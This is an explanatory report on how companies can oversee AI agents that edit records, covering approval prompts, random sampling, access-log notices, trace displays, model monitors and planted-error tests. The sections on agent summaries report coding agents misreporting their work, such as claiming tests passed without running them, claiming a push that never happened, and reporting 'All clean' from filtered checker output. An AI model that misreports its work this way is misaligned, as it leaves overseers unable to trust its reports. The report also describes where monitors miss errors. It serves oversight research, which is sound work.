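A company should rarely require a response, and mostly for the plan for a whole task and for steps it can't undo. Sorting changes by reversibility identifies those steps. The plan should go to the person who set the task. For a job that runs every night, that person can approve the plan once and review it again when the plan or the agent changes.

Software can keep the number of requests down. In Claude Code's new default mode, the classifier handles ordinary actions, and when it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval (Anthropic). For the company with 12,000 changes a day, a test of merges alone would raise about six flags a day. Reviewers would have time to look properly at six requests a day, though the 17% shows that keeping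 prompts few is not enough to make people careful.

The question matters at least as much as the number. People can answer both "Approve this merge?" and "Why are you approving it?" without reading anything. It would be better to show the salesperson both original records and ask for something that appears only there, such as each customer's date of birth. Software can check the answer, and someone who has just typed two dates 28 years apart is unlikely to merge the customers.

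None of the trials tested a question like this, so a company should try it on a small scale before relying on it. The answer must not appear in the agent's own summary, or people will copy it from there. The question also has to concern whatever is most likely to be wrong. Asking the salesperson to type the customers' surname, for example, would take just as long but wouldn't reveal any mistakes.

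If the salesperson doesn't answer, or presses a "don't know" button, the two customers' records should stay separate. Where waiting could hurt somebody, as with the gas leak, the request should go to a second person within minutes. Most of the agent's other changes, such as the corrected spellings of towns, don't need a button.

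## Random samples and notices to the people recorded

Exception flags and approval prompts work only where somebody has guessed in advance which changes might go wrong. Random sampling can reveal faults that nobody wrote a rule for, because a program picks changes from the whole log, giving each the same chance, and a reviewer reads them. For example, an agent that fills in missing dialling codes might give every customer in a border town the neighbouring country's code. A rule about failed operations or large deletions would not flag that, but anyone who knew the town and read one of the entries would see the mistake.

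### What a random sample can find

If a share p of all changes is harmful, a change drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n changes are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance of drawing at least one harmful change = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of changes that are harmful | Chance that 100 readings include one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 59 |
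| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 5,990 |

The company with 12,000 changes a day is in the bottom row. A reviewer there who spends 50 minutes a day reading 100 changes will come across a wrong dialling code about once in 20 working days, and another 119 will go unread in that time. If wrong codes made up a twentieth of all changes, the reviewer would almost certainly come across one on the first day. At the company's rate, the reviewer has to read about 6,000 changes, which takes 50 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If reviewers fail to recognise 30% of the wrong codes they read, they have to read about 8,600 changes for the same chance of catching one.

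Sampling is therefore a poor way to prevent rare harm. It is more useful for estimating how often harmful changes occur, as long as the company doesn't overinterpret a clean result. If a sample of n changes contains no harmful ones, the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 100, that limit is about 3%, which still allows for 360 harmful changes a day, 60 times as many as this company has.

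Over 60 working days, the reviewer would read 6,000 changes and might find three harmful ones. The company could then estimate that between one and 18 harmful changes are made each day. That range is wide, but it rules out 360. The company can also sample the changes it has decided not to read, or those that an exclusion keeps from being flagged. Without such samples, it would have only complaints to judge those decisions by.

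Random samples are more useful when errors come in batches. Suppose a bad instruction produces 120 harmful changes in one night. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen changes a day has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one of them, roughly the same as if 120 unrelated errors were spread over 20 days. But a reviewer who finds one error from the batch can trace it to the instruction and correct the other 119, while finding one unrelated error doesn't help find the rest.

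### Weighting the sample towards risky changes

The reviewer can do much better by reading more of the changes that are likely to go wrong. If 200 of the day's changes are merges and two of those are wrong, the reviewer might read 80 merges and 20 changes of other kinds:

| How the reviewer uses 100 readings | Chance of drawing a harmful change, if two of the six are merges | The same, if none of the six is a merge |
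|---|---|---|
| 100 from the whole log | 5% | 5% |
| 80 merges and 20 others | 64% | 1% |

For the same 50 minutes, the chance rises from 5% to 64%. The last column shows the result of guessing wrong about where the risk is. A company that reads only merges would never find the wrong dialling codes, so some of the sample should always come from the changes that look safe.

Estimates from a weighted sample must also account for how many changes each reading represents. The reviewer read 80 of the 200 merges, so each one stands for 2.5 merges. If the reviewer finds one bad merge among the 100 readings, the estimate is therefore two or three bad merges, not the 120 harmful changes a day that would come from applying the sample's 1% rate to all changes. Each of the other 20 readings stands for 590 changes, so a single bad one would raise the day's estimate by 590. The company should pool several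 months of readings before it believes any figure for the ordinary changes.

### An email to the person in the log

Random sampling is more likely to catch repeated misuse. UC Davis Health (2022), a Californian health system, told patients that an employee had looked at medical records without a work purpose between November 2017 and July 2022, although it routinely monitored access. If the employee had done so once a week, a random check of 1% of accesses would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would still have had to recognize that the access was improper.

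In Denmark, auditors examine a random sample of log files from the national health records twice a year, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017). The country detects a small number of abuses each year, some of which lead to a court sentence.

The response to a detection can matter as much as the detection. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large American teaching hospital. From January to July 2018, the hospital's monitoring software flagged 444 medical staff who had, without permission, opened the record of a patient they were not treating. About half of them received an email that night saying that the hospital had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access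 is a privacy violation. The others heard nothing. The hospital waited until the trial was over to discipline staff in both groups.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The software had caught everyone in both groups, but detection changed nothing for the 225 because they were never told about it. The difference between the groups came from telling people that somebody had looked.

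The email told staff that somebody had noticed their access and also reminded them of the rule, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The hospital requires prior written authorisation for staff to open the records of relatives, colleagues or friends, and some may have thought that a relative's spoken consent was enough. But American hospitals have to train their staff in privacy, so learning that somebody had noticed probably had the larger effect. A third group that received only a general reminder would have helped to separate the two.

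Of the 326 repeat accesses in the group without emails, 313 were to a record that the same employee had already opened. The email therefore stopped people from going back to the same patient, but there is much less evidence that it stopped them from looking up someone new. Only 13 of the repeat accesses involved a different patient, and the paper doesn't give the number of employees who made them. Software that treats an earlier access as a reason for a later one, as Fabbri and LeFevre's did, would have classed the other 313 as justified.

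There are several reasons for caution about the size of the effect:

- It comes from one hospital over seven months, and people flagged in July had little time to do it again.
- The study calls itself nonrandomised, but its text describes the selection as random, and so does the registry entry in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*. The paper doesn't explain how the selection worked.
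- The lead sponsor was Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Culbertson is its chief executive and co-founder, according to Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article*.
- The description of the statistics refers to hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, in a sentence that evidently belongs to another paper.
- The researchers counted only the accesses that the monitoring software caught, so a warned employee who switched to a colleague's login might have escaped the count.

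A gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be chance, and selection could explain it only if it were very lopsided. The paper's claim that a warning is 95% effective is less certain, and it applies only to people the hospital has already caught once.

### What carries over to agents

The emails went to people who knew what they had done and could lose their jobs. Neither is true of an agent that merged a father's record with his son's, and its next nightly run will start without the warning unless somebody adds it to the agent's instructions or memory. The message therefore has to go to the agent's operator, who sets its tasks and permissions.

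After a reviewer finds the bad merge, the operator can:

1. search the log for other merges that relied only on a name and an employer, and have somebody check those;
2. change the instructions so that the agent merges two contacts only if they share a personal detail such as a date of birth;
3. take away the agent's permission to merge, and let it submit a list of suspected duplicates instead.

Removing the permission is the most dependable way to prevent another bad merge, because the agent may not follow a new instruction. If the company relies on the instruction, it should sample merges again afterwards. If 1% of merges were wrong before the change, reading 299 and finding none wrong would give the company 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that. At 200 merges a day, this takes two days. For a fault that affects one change in 2,000, the company would need to read nearly 6,000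 changes, so it may not know for months whether the fix worked.

Operators may also become more careful once they learn that somebody reads their agents' logs. The hospital trial is only weak evidence for this, because an operator whose agent makes a mistake hasn't knowingly broken a rule. But the 225 employees who heard nothing are a warning to any company whose reviewers put their findings in a monthly report without telling the operators. If the operator never hears about the merge, the agent will probably make the next one in the same way.

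### Letting people see who used their data

Estonia lets citizens see part of the log that records them. When they sign in to the state portal, they can open the Data Tracker, which lists the organisations that have used their data, when and why. Pope (2020), in *Trust and accountability patterns in digital government*, reports about 30,000 visits a month. That is at most about 2% of Estonia's 1.3 million people, since some may have visited more than once. Some visitors came because a government agency had sent them there to avoid handling an enquiry itself.

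Supporters of the tracker don't think low use matters much. Pope quotes Luukas Ilves, a former Estonian digital policy official, as saying that transparency works "even if only 0.01% of people" actively use it, which would be about 130 Estonians. Ilves argues that officials know about the auditing and expect someone to discover improper access. Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate also calls the tracker a preventive mechanism, as Plantera reports in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*. Penalties are typically no more than €100, so the deterrent is that officials know the system records what they do.

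This is plausible, but neither Ilves nor Kirss gives a count of misuse before and after the tracker was introduced. The hospital trial supports them only in part, because its staff got an email about a particular access, whereas an Estonian official knows only that the person concerned might check the tracker one day. The 444 employees presumably knew that their hospital kept logs and were not deterred, although the trial couldn't count any colleagues who were.

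There is firmer evidence that the tracker helps to detect problems. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that the tracker exposed automatic queries without a legal basis. People checking their own entries could find, for instance, that a doctor had apparently opened their data when they hadn't had a recent appointment. Many institutions' software was routinely making a broader query than it should have. This resembles the problem with agents, because a program was doing its normal work with authorised access. A security team would have had little reason to question any single query, but patients could notice a suspicious one because they know roughly when they last saw a doctor.

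People can see only the queries that reach the tracker. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit checked about 2,000 bank statements without legal authority. The news came from the Chancellor of Justice, and the account holders had no way to look up the checks themselves. According to a memorandum on a bill before the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, the register through which authorities query banks did not store the content of the queries or let people see who had made them. Under the bill, authorities would have to connect to the tracker to use the register.

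Most other databases are missing from the tracker too, so an Estonian who finds nothing odd there can't rule out improper access to their data. Connection is voluntary, and only a small share of databases are connected, according to *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026), the memorandum by Sepp, Aas and colleagues on a separate bill that would make connection compulsory, with exceptions.

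### What patients make of access logs

Swedish patients can see the name, role and department of anyone who has opened their health record, and the date. *Evolving Perspectives on Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records in Sweden* (Moll, Rexhepi and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys of people who had signed in to their records. In 2016, 74.3% considered this kind of log valuable, and 69.4% did in 2022. In the 2022 survey, 97.8% valued seeing their test results.

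Most of these patients therefore like having the log, but the figures don't show how many read it. Also, only about 1% of active users completed the 2022 survey, which was part of a study of 29,334 people in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Estonia. *The NORDeHEALTH 2022 Patient Survey* (Hägglund, Kharko and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as convenience sampling, which here meant surveying whoever followed a link on the patient portal. People who care about their records were presumably more likely to follow it.

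*Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* covers 6,157 people from the same survey. About 11% said that someone had seen records they didn't want to share. In Sweden, another 31% didn't know whether this had happened to them. The 31% suggests that many people with access to a log aren't using it to find out, although a log wouldn't show every case, such as a relative reading over the patient's shoulder.

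People who do look may not understand what they see. In the interview study *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System*, one patient noticed that a health worker other than their dietitian had opened their old reports. The patient couldn't tell why and felt uncomfortable. The Estonian tracker's product owner told Pope that people care about the reasons for access and are more content when the description is better. It also matters whether the log names the person who opened the record. When Nøhr and colleagues wrote, Australia's log showed only the organisation, so a patient could not have spotted a nosy neighbour who worked there.

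Denmark sends patients a letter when a doctor opens their record without any sign of a treatment relationship, such as a hospital admission, a payment to their general practitioner or a referral to that specialist. Most accesses have one of these explanations, so letters are presumably rare enough that people open them.

### Telling the owner of a changed item

With an agent's changes, the equivalent of the patient is whoever would recognise an error and be harmed by it, such as the owner of an altered file, a colleague whose meeting has moved, or a customer whose record has changed. Someone who benefits from an error may not report it, so if an agent mistakenly gives a contractor access to the payroll folder, the notice should go to the folder's owner.

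These readers know things that a central reviewer doesn't, and they can divide the work among many people. If the company's 12,000 changes belong to 3,000 people, each person has four to check, which takes two minutes. But if the company only makes the log available and 2% of the owners look, it will hear about at most one harmful change in 50. It would do better to send owners notices, but only for changes that software can't explain, as Denmark does. Owners who received four notices a day would soon ignore them, as they do other routine email.

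A useful notice shows the old and new values, gives the agent's reason and offers a way to object. For example, "The March total in your report went from 4,200 to 2,400 because the agent removed rows it treated as duplicates" gives the owner something specific to dispute, unlike "An AI agent updated your file". The objection should reach a named person who can reverse the change and inform the agent's operator. Estonia has no central process for this, and citizens with a question have to email the agency concerned.

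The company shouldn't treat silence as approval, because the owner may never have opened the notice. When someone must read a change before it takes effect, a notice adds a check but doesn't replace that reading.

Once the father's and son's records are merged, the son's email address is just a secondary address on the father's record, so an ordinary notice would probably reach only the father. The company should write to both addresses before the merge and ask whether they belong to the same person. The message should leave out everything else in the two records, since one man may not want the other to read his record.

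## Making the change record easier to check

A flag or notice can lead a reviewer to the right record, but the reviewer still has to see what is wrong with it. An administrator who opens the entry for the merged father and son sees an authorised account and two matching names, so the merge can look correct. A better display, a better summary, or a second model that checks the record first might make the problem easier to see. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly on agents that browse the web or write code.

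### Three studies of how to display a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web for its user. Its standard display lists the agent's plan and every action, with short summaries in between and screenshots alongside. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

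In the first study, participants had the agent do three jobs at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna starters on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Small errors made the result wrong in 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order and read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

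Participants found the display long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter ones by hand for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links from its phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

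| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

(The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct response.)

Participants did worst with the flowchart and best with the specification, but each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. With the specification, participants were also slowest, found it hard to follow how the agent had worked, and went back to the full trace more often than with the other two displays.

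People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can carry out a step badly without changing the sequence of steps. For the aquarium, the right method is to find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the price of a pass, whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. Similarly, the right way to remove duplicates from the customer database is to find contacts with matching details and merge them, so a flowchart of the night's work would look the same with or without the bad merge.

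A list of assumptions points more directly to the error. In the customer database, it might include "two contacts with the same name and employer are the same person". Anyone who has dealt with a family firm could object that relatives who work together may share a name.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked a specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

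| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching one (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't give the second row, but its averages imply it. People caught no more errors with the new display. The two additional correct judgments came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

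The researchers express these differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. The 41 seconds saved give a g of 0.65, by convention a medium effect. If the times follow a bell curve, the average catch with the new display was quicker than about three-quarters of the catches with the old one. The rise in confidence when people missed an error had a g of 0.85, a large effect. On the same assumption, people were more confident in the average miss with the new display than in about four in five misses with the old one. For overall accuracy, g was 0.18, just under the usual threshold for a small effect.

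All of these estimates are rough because they come from just 12 people. The 95% range for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people somewhat less accurate or much more accurate. The range for speed includes zero, and the range for confidence starts at about zero.

Still, with the new display, people felt surer when they missed an error than when they caught one, so a manager couldn't pick out the doubtful reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers copied them from the agent's claims, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

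A second group found much the same pattern with a different design. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) starts from the observation that only about three of the 12 steps in a typical web task mattered for checking the answer. Its software picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters still applied and the evidence highlighted. Fourteen people tried it on eight tasks, half of which the agent had answered wrongly. The average time for a correctly completed task fell from 168 seconds to 130, and average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy went from 42 of 56 to 46 of 56, which could easily be chance.

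Both groups may have missed a real gain in accuracy, since their studies were small and both differences were in that direction. Even so, the time saved is worth having. A reduction of 15% to 22% would save another three or four hours a day at the company that had cut its reading to 20 hours a day. It would be unwise to drop a second check because reviewers now feel more certain. Selection can also leave out evidence. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, and a reader who sees only the selected pages can't tell what is missing.

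### Whether the agent's summary can serve as the record

The shortest record is the closing report the agent writes itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' closing reports mention about one action in eleven. They studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with agents, and compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its closing report. To make the three comparable, they sorted the actions in each into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. A language model extracted the claims from each report, and fixed rules or a model matched each claim to an entry in the log.

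A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, too few to cover them all. A report that did cover every action would be no quicker to read than the log. Low coverage therefore becomes a problem when the reader mistakes the report for the whole record.

Their finding that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent strays from it rests on this measure:

drift = share of the report's steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

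Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test. It reads once, edits twice and never tests, but its report lists all three steps. Drift is the share of reported steps that are in the plan minus the share that are in the log, which here is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The median drift across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally match the plan better than the log. The correlation between straying from the plan and drift was 0.55. Each report makes so few claims that the score for any one session is crude.

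The log did not support some of the agents' claims. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push command. A human coder read 99 claims that the fixed rules couldn't match and found support in the log for 36. Those were the difficult cases, so they don't show that two-thirds of everything agents report is unsupported.

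Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 435 reports from the same collection and checked each against the records of the work. They found that 162 reports (37%) had at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 had two or more. One researcher did the checking and another verified it.

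The agents had usually done real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. That share may be different for errors nobody noticed.

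Cruder misreporting seems less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which 14 agent set-ups worked on small projects, each with a tempting shortcut that would make the work look finished. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two products did so twice. This doesn't conflict with the result from Yang and colleagues, because they counted any unsupported claim in real work, while this test used small projects with one-line instructions.

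An agent's admission of failure appears to be more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' reports, all nine of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. With so few reports, the true share of inaccurate ones among those admissions could still be as high as about 13%, but a reviewer short of time should probably start with the claims of completion.

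A summary is thus useful as the agent's own account of its work, but unsuitable as the only record of it. Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of success should come with the version it applies to, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. One agent they studied had filtered a code checker's output down to a line confirming that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. If the line had been printed next to the claim, a reader could have noticed that it didn't support the claim.

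For the customer database, such a report might read: "Merged 60 pairs of contacts with the same name and employer. Did not compare dates of birth." An administrator could act on the second sentence. Yang and colleagues haven't tested how their proposals affect readers' decisions, so it's unknown whether people would.

### Letting a model read the trace first

Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did, but those commands were obviously dangerous. It is harder to recognise when an agent has chosen between two plausible readings of its instructions without saying so.

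*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors, which are models that look for such choices. It has three parts with 100 cases each. In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor has to find the behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covers. In the second, they made five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but still pass its tests, and the monitor has to find all five. The third part, which is the closest to reviewing an agent's record, uses real coding sessions cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to name the decision the agent should have asked the user about and cite one or two entries that prove it.

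On this third part, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for naming the decision, with half a point for a partly correct answer. They cited at least one of the reference entries in 34% to 55% of cases. Three of the models did worse on longer records, averaging 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third.

Sun and colleagues then rearranged the trace before the monitor read it. A program with no model in it grouped each request from the user with the actions that followed and the agent's reply, keeping references to the original entries. All eight models cited the right evidence more often, by 3 to 12 percentage points. The researchers also tested three of them on 50 sessions with a decision worth reporting and 50 without:

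| Monitor | Alarm when there was something to report: plain trace, then grouped | Alarm when there was nothing: plain trace, then grouped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90%, 94% | 88%, 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50%, 58% | 40%, 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46%, 54% | 36%, 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 90% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because it raised the alarm almost every time. GLM-5.3 with the grouped trace is the most useful of the three, but it missed nearly half of the decisions. If real problems were as rare as one in 2,000, even its 16% false-alarm rate would overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms, as with any other flag.

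The main difficulty was judging the evidence, not finding it. The researchers traced these three models' failures on the real sessions, and in every case the model had read the relevant entries but picked something else or misunderstood what they meant for the user. However, all eight models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, and stronger models now exist, so the scores probably understate what a company could get today.

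Models do much better when they have a definite claim to check. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and gave it a list of common ways reports go wrong. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. Given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the checker. Sun and colleagues also used different models and tasks, so the 87% isn't directly comparable with their result of roughly half. But it makes sense that checking "all tests pass" against a log is easier than noticing a decision that nobody mentioned.

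The bad merge involves both kinds of problem. "Removed 60 duplicates" is a claim, and a model could check it by comparing the pairs. The agent also chose to treat a shared name and employer as proof of a duplicate, and it may never have reported that choice.

### Mistakes that writer and reader share

A model that reviews another model's work may make the same assumptions. If the agent treated two contacts with the same name and employer as one person, a reviewer built on the same model may well do the same.

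Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's hand check gives some reason for concern, because a model was more lenient than the human coder. Of the 99 claims both judged, the model accepted 37 that the coder rejected, and rejected only seven that the coder accepted. Claude Code produced 83% of the sessions and the researchers used a Claude model to read the reports, so they list a possible bias towards a related model. They didn't compare it with an unrelated model, which might have been just as lenient.

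There is some evidence the other way. Sun and colleagues tried their review method inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then had to examine its own work. In one task, Codex without the review step reported that its checks of an outside service had passed. With the review step, it looked up where the response had come from, found a stored copy and no live request, and withdrew the claim. The researchers ran each of five such tasks only once with the review and once without, so this is more a demonstration than a test. But it shows that a model can correct its own mistake when it has to look at the evidence instead of rereading its conclusion.

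A company can reduce the risk by using an ordinary program for whatever comparisons it can do, such as matching dates of birth, and a model from a different developer for the rest. That model should be given the instruction, the log and the old values before the agent's explanation. Models from different developers may still make some of the same mistakes, so switching developers reduces the risk by an unknown amount.

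Someone then has to check the monitor's output, and people are not a perfect standard either. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently labelled 40 traces for whether the agent had verified its own work. Their agreement was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The automatic labels agreed with the people about as poorly. When reviewers disagree this much, a low score for the monitor may mean only that the question was vague.

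Reviewers seem to do better with more concrete questions. Sun and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 93 of 100 real sessions when they had to identify a particular decision and its evidence, though a raw percentage always looks better than a score that corrects for chance agreement. For the customer database, "Do these two records belong to the same person?" is a better question than "Did the agent check its work properly?"

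Reviewers should see some of the records the monitor passed as well as those it flagged. Each week, a salesperson could judge a few merges the monitor had accepted, using the original records, before seeing its verdict. The monitor should show which entries triggered each alarm so that a person can dismiss a false one in seconds.

### One change record in three versions

Suppose the agent in the overnight job of 300 changes also left 12 dialling codes blank because it couldn't find them.

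The first version is the raw log. These are three of its 300 lines:

```
02:13:58  crm-agent  update  contact 1180  town "Readng" -> "Reading"  ok
02:14:07  crm-agent  merge   contact 4417 into contact 2093            ok
02:14:09  crm-agent  update  contact 5526  code "" -> "0118"           ok
```

At 30 seconds a line, reading the whole record takes two and a half hours. A patient reader could catch an action that nobody asked for, such as a deletion, and later establish exactly when the bad merge happened. But the line for the bad merge looks like the lines for the 59 good ones. The 12 blank codes don't appear, because the agent didn't change them.

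The second version is the agent's summary:

> I cleaned up the customer database. I removed 60 duplicate contacts, corrected 150 town names and filled in all missing dialling codes. There were no errors.

This takes ten seconds. The reader could catch a misunderstanding of the whole job, such as correcting surnames instead of towns, or a number that was far too high. They would miss the merge, which is one of the 60, and would come away with a false belief about the dialling codes.

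For the third version, a program compares the instruction with the database as it stood before and after the run, and links each figure to the records behind it:

| Request | What changed | Still to decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 60 merges; 47 pairs shared a personal email address, mobile number or date of birth | 13 pairs shared none of these. First: 4417 and 2093, same name and employer, born 1961 and 1989 | Both records before the merge |
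| Correct towns | 150 corrections, all matching the postcode | None | Old and new values |
| Fill in dialling codes | 102 missing before, 12 missing after | 12 still blank | List of the 12 contacts |
| Anything else | No other changes | None | Full log |

Checking the 13 pairs and 12 blanks might take the reader 15 minutes. The reader can spot the merge from the two dates of birth, and the unfinished work from the count before and after. The table has a separate column for open questions and no ticks, because a row of ticks could make the reader confident without good reason.

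None of the studies tested this layout, and a bad matching rule would hide errors just as a bad summary would. If one of the 47 explained pairs is a couple who share an email address, the reader will probably never look at it.

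## Testing whether reviewers are reading

A company can have well-chosen flags, named reviewers and a clear change record without knowing whether anyone reads it. It can measure the reading in several ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Measure | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signed review forms | Somebody signed | One person can sign a month's forms in one sitting |
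| Records opened | The record was on a screen | People open records to clear them from a list |
| Time spent against length | The reviewer had time to read | A record left open over lunch counts as an hour's reading |
| Share of items questioned or rejected | The reviewer made some judgments | The right share depends on how many errors there are |
| Time from flag to correction | Somebody understood the problem and fixed it | Errors that reviewers wrongly dismiss never enter the average |
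| Share of planted errors found | The reviewer recognises errors like the planted ones | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |

The first two mainly help expose complete neglect. If nobody opened the records for March, the signature for March is not evidence of a review. But doctors in the Houston study failed to follow up alerts they had opened almost as often as alerts they hadn't.

The time a reviewer spends on a record is better evidence that they didn't read it than that they did. The overnight job's 300 changes take two and a half hours to read, so a reviewer who closes the record after four minutes can't have read them all, but one who takes three hours may have. In the experiment with hidden defects, programmers spent nearly six minutes on the average defect they missed, so no log of their time would have suggested neglect.

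The share of rejected items means little unless the company knows roughly what share to expect. A reviewer who reads 720 unsorted changes a day and rejects none is probably right on most days. The test for merges, however, raises about 115 flags in 20 working days, of which about 36 are real, so a reviewer who rejects none of them in a month almost certainly isn't looking. Setting a target for rejections would spoil the measure, since reviewers could meet it by objecting to trivial details such as commas.

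Time to correction covers more of the chain than the other measures, but the average can improve just because reviewers dismiss the difficult flags and fix the easy ones.

None of these measures shows how many errors the reviewers should have found. The company knows that number when it plants the errors itself.

### False bombs in real bags

Planting errors to test people is an old idea. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to suggestions for radar operators and industrial inspectors that Broadbent discussed in 1964. Airports now do it on a large scale with threat image projection, which many countries require by law. It works like this:

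1. The system picks between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags and adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of the real bag.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The system immediately reports whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
4. The system records whether the screener found the planted item.

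In the most informative study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to score one screener fairly, and whether the score predicts performance with real items.

Measuring a screener's performance takes many images, because some are much harder than others and a screener who gets an easy run looks better than they are. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8,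 which took an average of 214 images.

The standard formula for lengthening a test, called Spearman–Brown, fitted their data well:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82.

The researchers checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. An earlier study by other researchers had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images, so a screener who finds 90% of planted items may not find 90% of real ones.

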